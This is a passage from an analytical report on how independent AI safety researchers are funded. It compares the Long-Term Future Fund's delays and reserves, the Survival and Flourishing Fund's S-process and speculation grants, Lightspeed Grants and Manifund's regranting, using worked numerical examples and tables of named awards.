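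A reserve covering six months of spending at the 2023 target would have taken $6 million, about half of what the fund paid out in 2022. To save that much, the fund would have had to turn away many people who did get a first grant. A smaller reserve just for renewals would have meant turning away fewer. The managers said the policy could change and invited donors to argue against it.

### Waiting without notice

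The fund did not tell every applicant about the hold. A commenter on its July figures had just spoken to an applicant who knew nothing about it and suspected that their own application was affected. The applicant who had sent two unanswered emails in four months learned of the hold from the same discussion.

In September Zhang said the median wait was about one month and the mean about two. The fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks. He called the delays "obviously very bad" and said the shortage had made them worse. The managers were holding applications that would have passed the fund's earlier bar while they waited for donations or looked for another funder. He was also prioritizing fundraising over replying to applicants.

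One questioner said the fund couldn't "get it together on a basic level". Zhang accepted much of this. Parikh thought it unfair, because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka pointed to a fivefold rise in applications over one or two years. The fund's published averages to April 2023 show a rise of about 2.6 times, though the summer may have been busier. A commenter who had raised money for traditional charities guessed that foundations usually take three to six months to process an application, though their applicants are mostly organisations.

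JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, an organisation for people working in or entering the field, and had received money from the Long-Term Future Fund before. In 2023 the organisation ran out of money while waiting for the fund to decide on an application. Hepburn had lost a lot of sleep over the application and did not want to go through another, so by then even a grant would only have postponed the closure. A donor who could have paid for a whole year had hesitated, assuming that the fund was slow because it had doubts about the project. If Hepburn had known that the fund was short of money, it would have been easy to correct this assumption.

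Hepburn later argued that certainty is worth more than speed. An applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 can plan, but one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35 spends five days wondering whether to send an email. Averages don't help much, since an applicant who has waited past the median still doesn't know whether the answer will come tomorrow or next month. Several people told Hepburn they had been funded once or twice and then left their work because they could not face applying again. They got in touch after Hepburn complained in public, so they were unlikely to be typical, but no count of refused renewals would include their departures.

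Hepburn proposed that the fund work in fixed rounds, raising money and collecting applications over the same 90 days and announcing decisions on a firm date. Managers would then know their budget and could simply rank the applicants. Habryka objected that some of the fund's most valuable grants needed a very quick answer, and that some applications took far longer to evaluate than others. Fixed rounds would delay answers to the easy applications and force the fund to reject some of the hard ones. Hepburn replied that separate funds should handle urgent cases.

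### Fourteen researchers in parts, or ten upfront

The debate over instalments began when a reader of the appeal asked how urgently the fund needed money. Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match had ended. He called these figures mostly a gut impression. A donor found them hard to believe, since a 40% premium every three months is 160% a year, or 284% if it compounds. The donor suggested that if current applicants were that much better than those it could fund later, the fund should give them half of what they had asked for and decide on the rest in three months, when larger donors might have arrived.

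Linch Zhang replied for the fund in the comments on EA Funds' appeal. He wrote that a 12-month grant was "already quite rough" for an independent researcher, and that with three-month terms the fund would lose people to universities and companies. Most grantees could earn good money elsewhere, so he expected many of those who stayed to spend much of each term looking for a job. A project leader would struggle to hire anyone for three months, and it might be impossible to fund a graduate student for part of a semester.

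The donor agreed that each researcher would be better off with the money upfront, but would still rather fund 14 people in shorter instalments than 10 of similar quality upfront. Hepburn, by contrast, advised grantmakers to fund an application in full or reject it, rather than give too little and be disappointed by the results. A volunteer organiser, commenting on the announcement of the match, would have much preferred 30% of a requested budget to a refusal. This difference may be due to the type of project, since an organiser with 30% of the budget can run a smaller event, but a researcher with 30% of a stipend still has to pay the full rent.

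A simple calculation helps to test the donor's preference. At $10,000 a month, $600,000 buys 60 person-months. If each researcher loses one month per term to reapplying, the results are:

| Term | Number of grants | Months spent reapplying | Months of research | Cost per research month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 20 | 40 | $15,000 |
| 6 months | 10 | 10 | 50 | $12,000 |
| 12 months | 5 | 5 | 55 | $10,909 |

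Twenty people on three-month grants do 20% less research in total than ten people on six-month grants, because each has two months for research instead of five. Extending the grants from six months to a year on the same budget adds only five more months of research in total, so most of the lost research time comes from very short grants.

The example assumes that reapplying takes a month whatever the length of the grant, that everyone reapplies, and that nobody has a gap in pay or quits. A month is probably too long for a short renewal form, and writing up results for a funder can be useful research. But the table leaves out the managers' time and Zhang's main worry. If each researcher on a three-month grant also spent two weeks looking for a job, the 20 grants would yield only 30 months of research.

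The table also gives all applicants' research equal value, while the donor's case rested on Parikh's guess that money was worth 40% more now. Suppose that a month of research by a current applicant is worth 1.4 units, that a later applicant's is worth 1, and that another $600,000 arrives after three months. If each grant loses a month to reapplying, paying ten current applicants for six months and then ten later ones for six months produces 50 × 1.4 + 50 × 1 = 120 units. Paying 20 current applicants for three months and renewing them all for another three produces slightly less, 80 × 1.4 = 112. If reapplying takes only half a month, instalments produce more, 140 units against 132, and the two plans are equal at three-quarters of a month. So the donor's idea was reasonable if renewals could be quick.

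The case for shorter instalments also depended on the second $600,000 arriving. If it didn't arrive and each term lost a month, the ten six-month grants would still produce 70 units of research, while the 20 three-month grants would produce 56 and leave twice as many people without pay halfway through their projects. The donor asked whether money might be just as tight when the next applications came in. Zhang thought this was possible but unlikely. He said that if donations stayed at around $100,000 a month, the fund would have to think seriously about shrinking or closing.

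Guaranteeing the second payment would have spared researchers the reapplication and most of the job-hunting, but the fund would have been promising money it did not have. Zhang preferred to get the promise from donors. He pointed out that the $140 in Parikh's comparison was money a donor might be thinking of giving later without having told the fund. If a large donor made a firm commitment, EA Funds could probably borrow against it and pay researchers for a full term straight away.

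## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

In 2023, while the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, the grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn gave away about $42 million, up from $18 million the year before. An independent researcher could seek this money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it was designed for charities. Lightspeed Grants, which ran that summer, took applications from anyone.

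### How the S-process divides the money

The S stands for simulation. Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and Andrew Critch developed the process so that several donors could rely on several advisers without accidentally paying for the same thing twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) outlined it when announcing that year's second round, and Zvi (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, gave an insider's account. Zvi is a blogger who evaluated applications in 2021 and 2024. The steps are:

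1. The funders choose a group of recommenders, often six, who read the applications.
2. Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, a curve showing what one more dollar would be worth at each level of funding.
3. Software simulates the spending. The recommenders take turns, and each turn sends $1,000 to whichever application that recommender values most at that point, counting what it has already received.
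4. The recommenders discuss the applications, revise their curves and run the simulation again. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.
5. The funders decide how much money each recommender directs, and can still change the final amounts.

Suppose one recommender has $110,000 and two projects to consider. The first dollar for project X is worth 10, in arbitrary units, and the value falls evenly to 0 at $100,000. Project Y starts at 5 and also falls to 0 at $100,000. If X has received x dollars and Y has received y dollars, the next dollar is worth:

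- 10 − x/10,000 at project X
- 5 − y/20,000 at project Y

The first $50,000 goes to X, because until then another dollar there is worth more than 5, the value of Y's first dollar. At that point another dollar is worth 5 at either project, and lowering that value by 1 takes $10,000 for X and $20,000 for Y. The remaining $60,000 lowers it to 3 at both, with $20,000 going to X and $40,000 to Y. X ends up with $70,000 and Y with $40,000, and moving money from one to the other would lose more value than it gained.

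This is a sensible way to divide money between two charities that can each do a bit more or a bit less. It works less well if Y is one person who asked for $100,000, a year's pay, and gets just under five months' worth. A recommender can prevent this by drawing a different curve, but that used to be difficult because in 2021 recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money became useless, and how the curve bent between the two.

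Those settings also rewarded large requests. If X had convinced the recommender that it could use $200,000, the value of each extra dollar to X would have fallen half as fast, and the same $110,000 would have split into $105,000 for X and $5,000 for Y. A person asking for a salary usually can't find a use for another $100,000, though a charity often can. By 2024 recommenders could build the curve from several straight lines, so they could give the first $100,000 a very high value and anything beyond it almost none. Zvi used this to avoid rewarding inflated requests, but he guessed that asking for more still helped applicants slightly on average.

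The funders have the final say, and their decisions can differ from the S-process's recommendations. In the second round of 2023, the S-process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million.

### Whether one advocate is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that the S-process tends to favour applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. Zvi advises that "finding a champion or champions that value you highly" matters most.

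Suppose six recommenders each run out of money when the next dollar is worth 3 to them, as in the example above. One application is worth 10 per dollar to one recommender and nothing to the other five, an average of 1.7. Another is worth 2 per dollar to all six. Only the first gets funded, although the second has the higher average. The Long-Term Future Fund, which averaged its managers' scores, would have ranked the second application higher.

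The fund has since given consensus some weight. By 2024 its software included an artificial recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this recommender directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, about 10%. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a safety research organisation. AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects for newcomers, got its whole $200,000 from three recommenders asked to pay particular attention to freedom, and nothing from the six on the main panel. The published figures don't separate those three, so the support may have come from only one of them or from several.

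So one strong advocate can secure a grant if the application reaches the recommenders and the advocate has enough money to direct. Applicants whom nobody on the panel knows are less likely to find an advocate. Zvi had around $1 million to direct and well over 100 applications to assess, most of which he read once. He was most confident when someone he trusted was working on a project or vouched for it, or when he could check an impressive result himself. He admitted that this favoured insiders and that he didn't know how to fix it.

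He also thought it was hard to get recommenders to back "a bunch of abstract math" that might matter enormously, and harder still when they were judging the track record of someone who had applied for more funding. He still funded some long-term theoretical work himself, though he gave it less weight than in 2021 because he thought advanced AI might arrive soon.

The more serious problem for a research agenda is that the fund brings in new recommenders for every round, so a researcher with one enthusiastic supporter in 2024 might need to find another in 2025. The fund also warns that past funding doesn't mean an applicant will get more.

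### How the money reached individuals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to charities and to companies in a few countries, and others make the payments. It referred smaller projects without a host institution to its sister body, Survival and Flourishing Projects, which also offered service contracts. An individual could therefore get Tallinn's money through the sister body, a fiscal sponsor, or another funder that Tallinn supported.

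The 2025 round included at least four awards for research led by a named person. In the table, "speculation grant" means money paid out before the round ended.

| Recipient | Speculation grant | Recommended by the round | Total due | Charity receiving the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $20,000 | $593,000 | $593,000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ashgro, half each |
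| John Wentworth | $200,000 | $258,000 | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $130,000 | $230,000 | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $210,000 | Good Forever Foundation |

These grants are large compared with the Long-Term Future Fund's, which averaged less than $40,000, though the Eisenstat award may cover more than one person. They are also for general support, with no published term, so a researcher who gets $230,000 can stretch it over a longer period, which is difficult with a six-month stipend. The requirement to have a sponsor therefore did not stop well-known researchers from getting substantial support, and that support looked more like an organisation's budget than the stipends described so far.

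Needing a sponsor added a step before the application, and the fund doesn't help applicants find one. Lightcone could sponsor Wentworth and Lorell, but a newcomer would first have to persuade a charity to take responsibility for work that nobody had funded yet.

People without sponsors could get this money through other funders. In the second half of 2023 the S-process recommended $564,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lightspeed added $197,659. The two sums together would have covered about six weeks of that fund's grantmaking at the time. MATS, the mentoring programme, received a speculation grant of $885,000. A researcher who got some of this money dealt with the Long-Term Future Fund or MATS and had to meet its standards and terms.

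### Speculation grants

A full S-process round is too slow for someone whose pay is about to end. In 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 20 volunteers, called speculators, a combined $4 million to award without waiting for a round, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, about 40 speculators had a combined budget of roughly $20 million.

*SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) says a decision can come within a week of the request but does not guarantee a date. The fund's general guidance (2026) says most applicants hear within a few weeks to a month. Payment usually follows within a month, though checks can add one to three months. That is probably fast enough for a researcher with two months of pay left, if nothing goes wrong.

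A speculation grant is an advance that the fund subtracts from the recommended amount when the next round ends. Wentworth was due another $58,000 in 2025, because he had already been awarded $200,000 of the $258,000 recommended for him. Payor's speculation grant was $8,000 larger than the round's recommendation, so he was due nothing more but could keep the difference.

The round also determines how much each speculator can give away next. In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant. The recommenders later judge the grant to have been as valuable as $33,000 of the best-spent money in the round. Tallinn's settlement budget is three times the assessed value of all the speculation grants, so the speculator gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000. If the recommenders had judged the grant worthless, she would have had $150,000 left.

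This gives speculators a reason to fund whatever the next recommenders will probably like. A speculator can back something unpopular, but one who keeps doing so will run out of money. An unfashionable agenda could therefore get one fast grant from an admirer but struggle to get later ones.

Speculation grants began as an extra for urgent cases. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) was the first to require every applicant to the main round to request one. Zvi reports that an application needed at least $10,000 from the speculators to go forward, unless a recommender specifically asked to see it. He thought this had greatly raised the quality of the applications he read.

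The fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so applications without one rarely reached the recommenders. This does not mean that 95% of applicants received one.

### From two rounds a year to one

The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and has run one main round a year since. The totals below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, from its announcement of that year's results.

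| Year | Main rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | 2 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | 2 | $42.3 million, including $9.6 million through Lightspeed |
| 2024 | 1 | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.9 million, some of it conditional on matching donations |

The 2024 figure leaves out a separate $4.1 million round for work on computer hardware. Funding has mostly grown, but applicants have fewer chances to apply for it. JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, described being rejected in one round and applying again in the next, when there were two a year. With one round a year, rejected applicants must wait a year to try again unless a speculator funds them sooner.

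Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for 2026, applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and speculators had until 6 May to make an applicant eligible. The fund planned to announce its recommendations in September and expected the money to go out by the end of the year. An applicant who waited for the full process could therefore be paid eight months after applying. Past grantees must submit a new application. Grantees must normally make their results, including any software, open to everyone.

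The main round has $14–28 million, at least half of it for the general track and the rest for tracks on freedom and fairness. Another $6–12 million is for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so less than the $20–40 million total is available for alignment research. The fund gives feedback only to applicants it recommends for funding, so a researcher whose renewal fails will not learn from the fund whether the recommenders disliked the work, never read it closely or ran out of money.

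### Lightspeed's single round

Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had by then been a grantmaker for more than five years. He wanted applicants to explain in plain terms what they would do and why they were suited to it, and thought the form should take one or two hours. Anyone likely to put it off could fill it in during a weekly video call. Individuals could apply without a fiscal sponsor, because Hack Club Bank would sponsor successful applicants who needed it.

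Applications closed on 6 July, and the 60-day target meant answers around the start of August. Urgent grants, which had a 14-day target, came out of the budgets of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators. About five evaluators considered the other applications using a version of the S-process. If four of them wanted to give a project the same $1,000, the software charged each of them $250 and returned the other $750 to each to spend elsewhere.

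Lightspeed announced a budget of $5 million. About 600 applicants requested a total of $150 million, or $350 million if they were given all they could use. Lightspeed told rejected applicants that it could fund only about 3% of applications, but that figure was actually the share of the requested money that $5 million would cover.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for the second half of 2023 lists 95 Lightspeed awards worth $9.62 million, so roughly one applicant in six received funding. The money came in two instalments, the first of about $5.7 million, close to the announced budget, and the second of about $3.9 million. Of the 95 recipients, 27 received money only from the second instalment.

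The table shows the awards whose titles combine a person's surname with technical alignment research or training for it.

| Award | First instalment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Payor, alignment research | $210,000 | $266,000 |
| Wang, AI safety research | $233,500 | $244,500 |
| Carey, AI safety research | $0 | $191,000 |
| Raffel, review of alignment methods | $0 | $111,000 |
| Jha, agent foundations | $85,400 | $100,400 |
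| Nabeshima, interpretability | $69,900 | $88,900 |
| Thibodeau, alignment research | $71,000 | $88,000 |
| Levoso, interpretability of algorithms | $0 | $86,000 |
| Shai, interpretability | $57,500 | $75,500 |
| Farnik, interpretability | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Bloom, trajectory models | $0 | $52,000 |
| Carroll, developmental interpretability | $31,900 | $50,900 |
| Jose, interpretability | $47,300 | $50,300 |
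| Bhatt, AI safety research | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Fox, agency research | $31,500 | $32,500 |
| Khan, oversight through AI debate | $0 | $20,000 |
| Pope, alignment research | $9,800 | $10,800 |
| Hu, alignment training | $9,600 | $10,600 |
| Krachun, AI safety research | $8,900 | $9,900 |
| Howe, safety of reinforcement learning | $4,900 | $5,900 |
| Hiremath, interpretability tools | $0 | $1,000 |

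These 21 awards total about $1.6 million, a sixth of what Lightspeed gave away. The real share for individuals was probably higher, because the table leaves out projects with less obvious titles. One omitted project, Hebbar's on "cognition theory", received $269,200, more than anyone in the table. But some of the surnames may stand for a small team, or for someone who already had a university job. The announcement gives no terms, so the amounts can't be converted into monthly pay.

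The median award in the table, $52,000, went to a study of trajectory models. The recipient was almost certainly Joseph Bloom, who had received $50,000 for six months from the Long-Term Future Fund earlier that year to study decision transformers, a type of trajectory model. The Lightspeed award appears to have served as a renewal of that grant. But all of it came from Lightspeed's second instalment, so he would have received nothing if Lightspeed had stopped at its original budget.

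### Was it fast?

Hepburn and Habryka discussed Lightspeed's speed in the comments on *Uncommon career advice*, where Hepburn was describing his experience with funders. Hepburn remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected, though still "pretty quick overall". He thought it was a mistake to name a fund after speed when every other funder was failing to be fast, and strange to use the S-process for a fund meant to be quick. He still wanted Lightspeed to run again. It had given applicants a clear date and kept them informed.

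Habryka replied that Lightspeed had generally kept to its timetable or extended it only slightly. He said that everyone heard within two weeks whether they would get an urgent grant, and that the main decisions came at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later. Lightspeed later received more money and reversed some of its rejections.

On 29 July 2023, Lightspeed emailed more than 200 applicants to say they could expect a decision around 14 August and money by the end of the month, about two weeks late. The email mostly supports Habryka's account of the main round, but it fits less well with what he said about urgent requests. These applicants had asked to be considered for an urgent grant as well as for the main round, and Lightspeed told them in the email, 23 days after applications closed, that the time for urgent grants was over. Some may have heard earlier that no speculator had picked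 them, but the email reads as though their urgent requests had still been open until then.

The second instalment probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. An applicant whom Lightspeed rejected in August and funded later would remember a long wait, even though the first answer came roughly on time. Either way, Lightspeed was much faster than a full round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

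### Why there was no second round

Lightspeed had told applicants that future rounds would probably have more money. In his reply to Hepburn, Habryka explained why there had been no further rounds. The five evaluators had received $20,000 each, and the round had taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it his own. He valued his time to the organisation at about $700,000 a year, although he was not taking a salary. He thought Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to run Lightspeed again.

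That is about 5% of the roughly $10 million it distributed, which seems cheap for choosing among 600 applicants. But donors were less willing to fund the selection work than the grants themselves. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only the LessWrong site. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. FTX was also suing Lightcone at the time. Habryka was interested in reviving Lightspeed but didn't know whether Lightcone could sustain it.

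None of these reasons related to the grantees' performance. A researcher could have had an excellent year on a Lightspeed grant and still had no one there to ask for another year of funding.

How much this hurt depended on when the money ran out. Suppose two researchers each received a stipend at the end of August 2023, one for six months and one for twelve. The first needed new money in March 2024, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round was not due to pay out until the end of October. She would have needed a speculation grant and a sponsor, or else had to try a Manifund regrantor or the Long-Term Future Fund, which was then accepting about one application in five. The second needed money in September 2024 and could have applied to the October round, again with a sponsor. She faced a gap of about two months unless she got a speculation grant.

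She would also have been mostly a new applicant at each of these funders. The people who had chosen her the year before had no further role, and she would have had to explain the agenda again to someone comparing it with other proposals. People with good connections had some continuity, since Tallinn's money supported both programmes and Habryka was one of the fund's speculators. Payor seems to have managed the change, receiving $266,000 from Lightspeed in 2023 and $210,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. His is the only surname in the table of Lightspeed awards that also appears among the four research awards from 2025, though others may have found money elsewhere or taken jobs.

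## Manifund's regranting programme

At Manifund, one person can decide to pay a researcher without a committee vote or a funding round. The Future Fund, FTX's charitable fund, pioneered this kind of delegated giving and distributed about $100 million through it in six months. Manifund started its own version in 2023 with about $2 million, also for six months.

### How a donation becomes a grant

A donor gives money to Manifund's registered charity and divides it among regrantors, or lets Manifund divide it. Regrantors can spend their budgets on charities, companies or individuals, and they publish their reasons for each grant. Most grants start with a conversation. The researcher then posts a public project page with a plan and a budget, and the regrantor commits money to it. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission, then send the money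 to the researcher's account on the site. The researcher can withdraw it without having to find a fiscal sponsor.

When the programme launched, Manifund expected to make each grant less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025, in urgent cases, it could get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

Researchers who don't know a regrantor can post a project on Manifund, where a regrantor may notice it and members of the public can also donate. But Joel Becker guessed in *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor* that regrantors had first come across most of the funded projects elsewhere.

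A regrant is like one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants, except that no panel scores it afterwards. Manifund and its donors decide informally how much each regrantor can give away next. A few weeks into the 2023 programme, Manifund gave two regrantors another $50,000 each because it liked their grants, according to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

### Budgets in 2023 and 2025

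The 2023 programme had two groups of regrantors. An anonymous donor chose five well-known experts, who could each spend up to about $400,000 from a pool of $1.4 million. Manifund picked another 11 people and gave them about $50,000 each. According to Manifund's retrospective on 2023, most of the money for this second group came from a general grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had made to Manifund. Researchers could already apply to that fund, but the regrantors now decided how to spend this money.

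Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced that year's first ten regrantors. Each had at least $100,000 to grant, and Manifund suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for early-stage projects. It wanted regrantors who could spend at least five hours a month, and mostly avoided people who already made grants for a living. It advised regrantors to "fund people, not projects", as start-up investors do.

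### Repeat grants and shared grants

As of 6 July 2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* put the programme's total since 2023 at $5.1 million, in 331 grants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. That is about $15,400 per grant and $25,400 per project. The averages differ because many projects received more than one grant. Some of the additional grants came from a second regrantor, while others came from the same regrantor, and only these repeat grants resemble renewals.

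The page lists individual grants only for the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Sorting those 146 grants by project and regrantor gives:

| Grant | Number |
|---|---|
| First grant to a project in the cycle | 88 |
| First grant from an additional regrantor | 45 |
| Another grant from the same regrantor, same month | 8 |
| Another grant from the same regrantor, later month | 5 |

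Most of the extra grants came from different regrantors funding the same project. Two of the five in the last row were from Becker to AI Digest, a team that makes interactive explainers about AI. Another was a second $10,000 for someone working full-time for three months on software for testing AI models. It came a month after the first, so it was probably an instalment for the same three months. The table leaves out anyone who returned under a new project title or who had last received money in an earlier cycle, so renewals may be more common than it shows. Still, it contains no clear case of a regrantor paying an individual alignment researcher for a second term.

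Grant sizes also varied widely around the averages. About half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, and many of those paid for conference travel or small contributions to somebody else's project. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about two-fifths of the $2 million. The largest recipient was Forethought, a research organisation that got $365,000 from five regrantors. Few of the grants look like a salary for one person. Two that do are Becker's $38,000 for "general career support" and his $32,000 for someone's three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering.

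### Three researchers

Joseph Bloom had been working independently on his Long-Term Future Fund grant for about six months when he sought funding through Manifund in July 2023. Abramovitch, one of the regrantors with a small budget, gave him $25,000, and Dylan Mavrides, a private donor, gave another $25,000 through the site. They funded him mostly because of his record. He maintained TransformerLens, a widely used package for studying the insides of language models, and taught on a training programme. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, recommended him highly.

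Bloom planned to study how decision transformers represent their goals. In his progress report on Manifund's site, he described finding and changing a model's internal representation of the simple grid world it moved through. Progress was slower than he expected, and he didn't think he could claim to have made a real difference to alignment or interpretability. Meanwhile, other researchers had made rapid progress with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into concepts that people can recognise. Bloom asked Abramovitch and Mavrides whether he could switch to these, and they agreed.

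This is a good argument for having one or two people behind a grant. Bloom could abandon a disappointing plan halfway through without writing a new application, and his funders already knew enough from his monthly updates to answer him. But they did not pay for the next stage. Bloom reported that Lightspeed had funded him for another six months, a detail missing from Lightspeed's published list of awards. He had now had three grants of about $50,000, each for roughly six months. They kept him paid continuously or nearly so, but he had to persuade a different funder each time.

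Robert Long's $7,200 grant for five weeks of work shows how a regrantor can use private knowledge. Long had ideas for experiments on AI consciousness and good contacts at AI companies, but was unsure whether to ask anyone for funding. Becker, who made the grant, wrote on the Manifund page for *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood* that he had been encouraging Long for months. Long would not have applied to an ordinary funder. He used the time to finish a paper with Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, on whether an AI system's reports about itself could help show that it has moral status. Another donor had offered to help pay for an extension if the five weeks went well, but Long went on to found Eleos AI.

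Thane Ruthenis works alone on a theory of how to build an AI system's model of the world so that people can read and edit it, without also building something that pursues goals. In November 2025 Thomas Larsen, by then a regrantor, gave the project $40,000. The grant list doesn't include the grant's length. In an earlier application on Manifund's site, Ruthenis had asked for $7,500 a month, with $6,000 for salary and $1,500 for computing and expert advice, and expected the work to take about two years. At that rate $40,000 would last just over five months.

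Ruthenis's update on the project's Manifund page gave a 50% chance of finishing the theory within 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. Paying $7,500 a month from December 2025 to December 2027 would cost $187,500, so Larsen's grant would cover about a fifth of that period. Ruthenis also warned that there was no empirical or formal measure of progress, so a regrantor asked for more money would have to judge half-finished mathematics or trust someone who could. One commenter liked Ruthenis's thinking but had little confidence in their own judgment, as a junior researcher with limited experience of theory.

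Ruthenis was already looking for a wider range of funders before Larsen's grant (*Research Agenda*, 2025), and was still advertising for more in March 2026, four months after the grant. This may have been ordinary caution rather than a sign that money was about to run out, but it meant that Ruthenis had to raise funds during the hardest stage of a long theoretical project.

### Why regrantors rarely renew

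A regrantor with $100,000 who pays one researcher $7,500 a month for a year spends $90,000 and has $10,000 left for other grants. The programme encourages her to spend the money differently, because Manifund's donors want her to find people whom larger funders have missed, and a researcher with a year of published results is less likely to be one of them. Jesse Richardson, who worked for Manifund, hoped that other funders would take over once a project needed more than regrantors could offer.

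Becker also worried that giving regrantors more money would lead to weaker grants. He thought each regrantor's early grants looked unusually good because they went to the best opportunities that person knew about. Manifund similarly argues in its appeal for 2026 that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. If this is right, it makes more sense to keep adding regrantors than to give existing ones more money. But a researcher may then find that the regrantor who funded their work last year has no budget this year.

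Becker's experience suggests that personal knowledge is also scarcer than the model assumes. He had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of the eight grants he listed came from asking that network for recommendations, and only Long's came from something he would have known anyway. He guessed that he had spent too little time talking to people in person, and that people don't bring plans for new organisations to someone with only a fraction of a $50,000 budget left.

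Regrantors have other jobs, and their involvement varies over time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was the most active of the large regrantors in 2023, with nine grants to technical AI safety projects. The list for the 2025 cycle includes no grants from him. Anyone he had funded in 2023 who wanted more funding in that cycle would have had to persuade somebody else, though Abramovitch, Becker and several others were still regrantors. One 2023 regrantor withdrew within weeks for personal reasons.

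Annual budgets made the timing worse. Until the last couple of weeks of 2023, the large regrantors seemed likely to leave much of their money unspent. Then three of them recommended so many grants that Manifund ran out of money and had to refuse two it would normally have approved, which both applicants had probably been expecting. In its retrospective, Manifund concluded that it should avoid giving regrantors a reason to wait until a week before their budgets expired. Applicants could not have planned for the rush, because it depended on how much money a few busy regrantors had left in December.

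Regrantors made at least one quick repeat grant in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for computing to a group of MATS projects that Perez was mentoring. Two months later, after seeing their progress and learning that they were still short of money, he gave another $200,000. Staged funding should work this way, because someone who already understands a project can decide without the delay of a new evaluator catching up. But Aschenbrenner could do this because he had an unusually large budget, and the money paid for computing rather than salaries.

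Manifund said in the 2023 retrospective that regrantors and grantees had little contact once a grant had gone out, so Bloom's monthly updates were probably unusual.

### Grants that fitted badly

Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, picked three grants that he thought were a poor use of the programme, even if the recipients were doing good work:

- Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, for a confidential new test of AI models. Other funders couldn't learn much from the project page, Epoch already had large donors, and Richardson worried that such tests help companies make AI more capable.
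- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. A donor who wanted to support the organisation could have given to it directly.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management. Richardson thought it might be growing faster than its leaders could handle.

Hendrycks objected that his publication had been running for only two weeks. Gleave defended his grant, partly because SaferAI couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy and so had fewer other sources of funding. Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, noticed that each was a large grant from one extremely busy regrantor to an organisation that already had money. He was unsure how significant this was, because most projects are funded by a single regrantor anyway. In the 2025 cycle, 63 of the 88 projects were.

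All three complaints are about organisations, and none suggests that Manifund regretted paying individuals. But the review is weak evidence that the grants to individuals went well, because Richardson hand-picked his examples and said he had low confidence in his opinions.

Regrantors also played the donor chicken that Habryka had described. Chen recalled this happening with Timaeus, a new research group, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, although everyone thought both were obviously good. Becker sometimes made a small grant early to break such deadlocks.

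### Public applications

Manifund publishes the recipient's name, the amount, the plan and the regrantor's reasons. This can bring in other donors. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to write a survey of AI safety research in 2024, and two regrantors gave $9,000. Chen mentioned the project in a forum post, where an Open Philanthropy grantmaker saw it. According to Manifund's invitation to self-funded regrantors, Open Philanthropy paid for the rest, but according to Richardson's more detailed account, it gave $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000.

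A commenter on the 2023 launch pointed out that public applications expose people with very unusual names more than someone called John Smith, because a web search for an unusual name will find the application. This may deter some good applicants. The commenter thought Manifund could reduce the problem by making pages harder to find through a search for the applicant's name.

Chen preferred to keep almost everything public, though he saw about a 30% chance that the policy would change within a year. Manifund told people with sensitive projects to try the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy. That was reasonable advice while Manifund was one small funder among several, but it left those applicants without the fastest option. Independent researchers have another reason to hesitate, because a future employer can see that nobody met their salary request.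 It is hard to say how much this matters because no one can count the people who never applied.

### Changes for 2026

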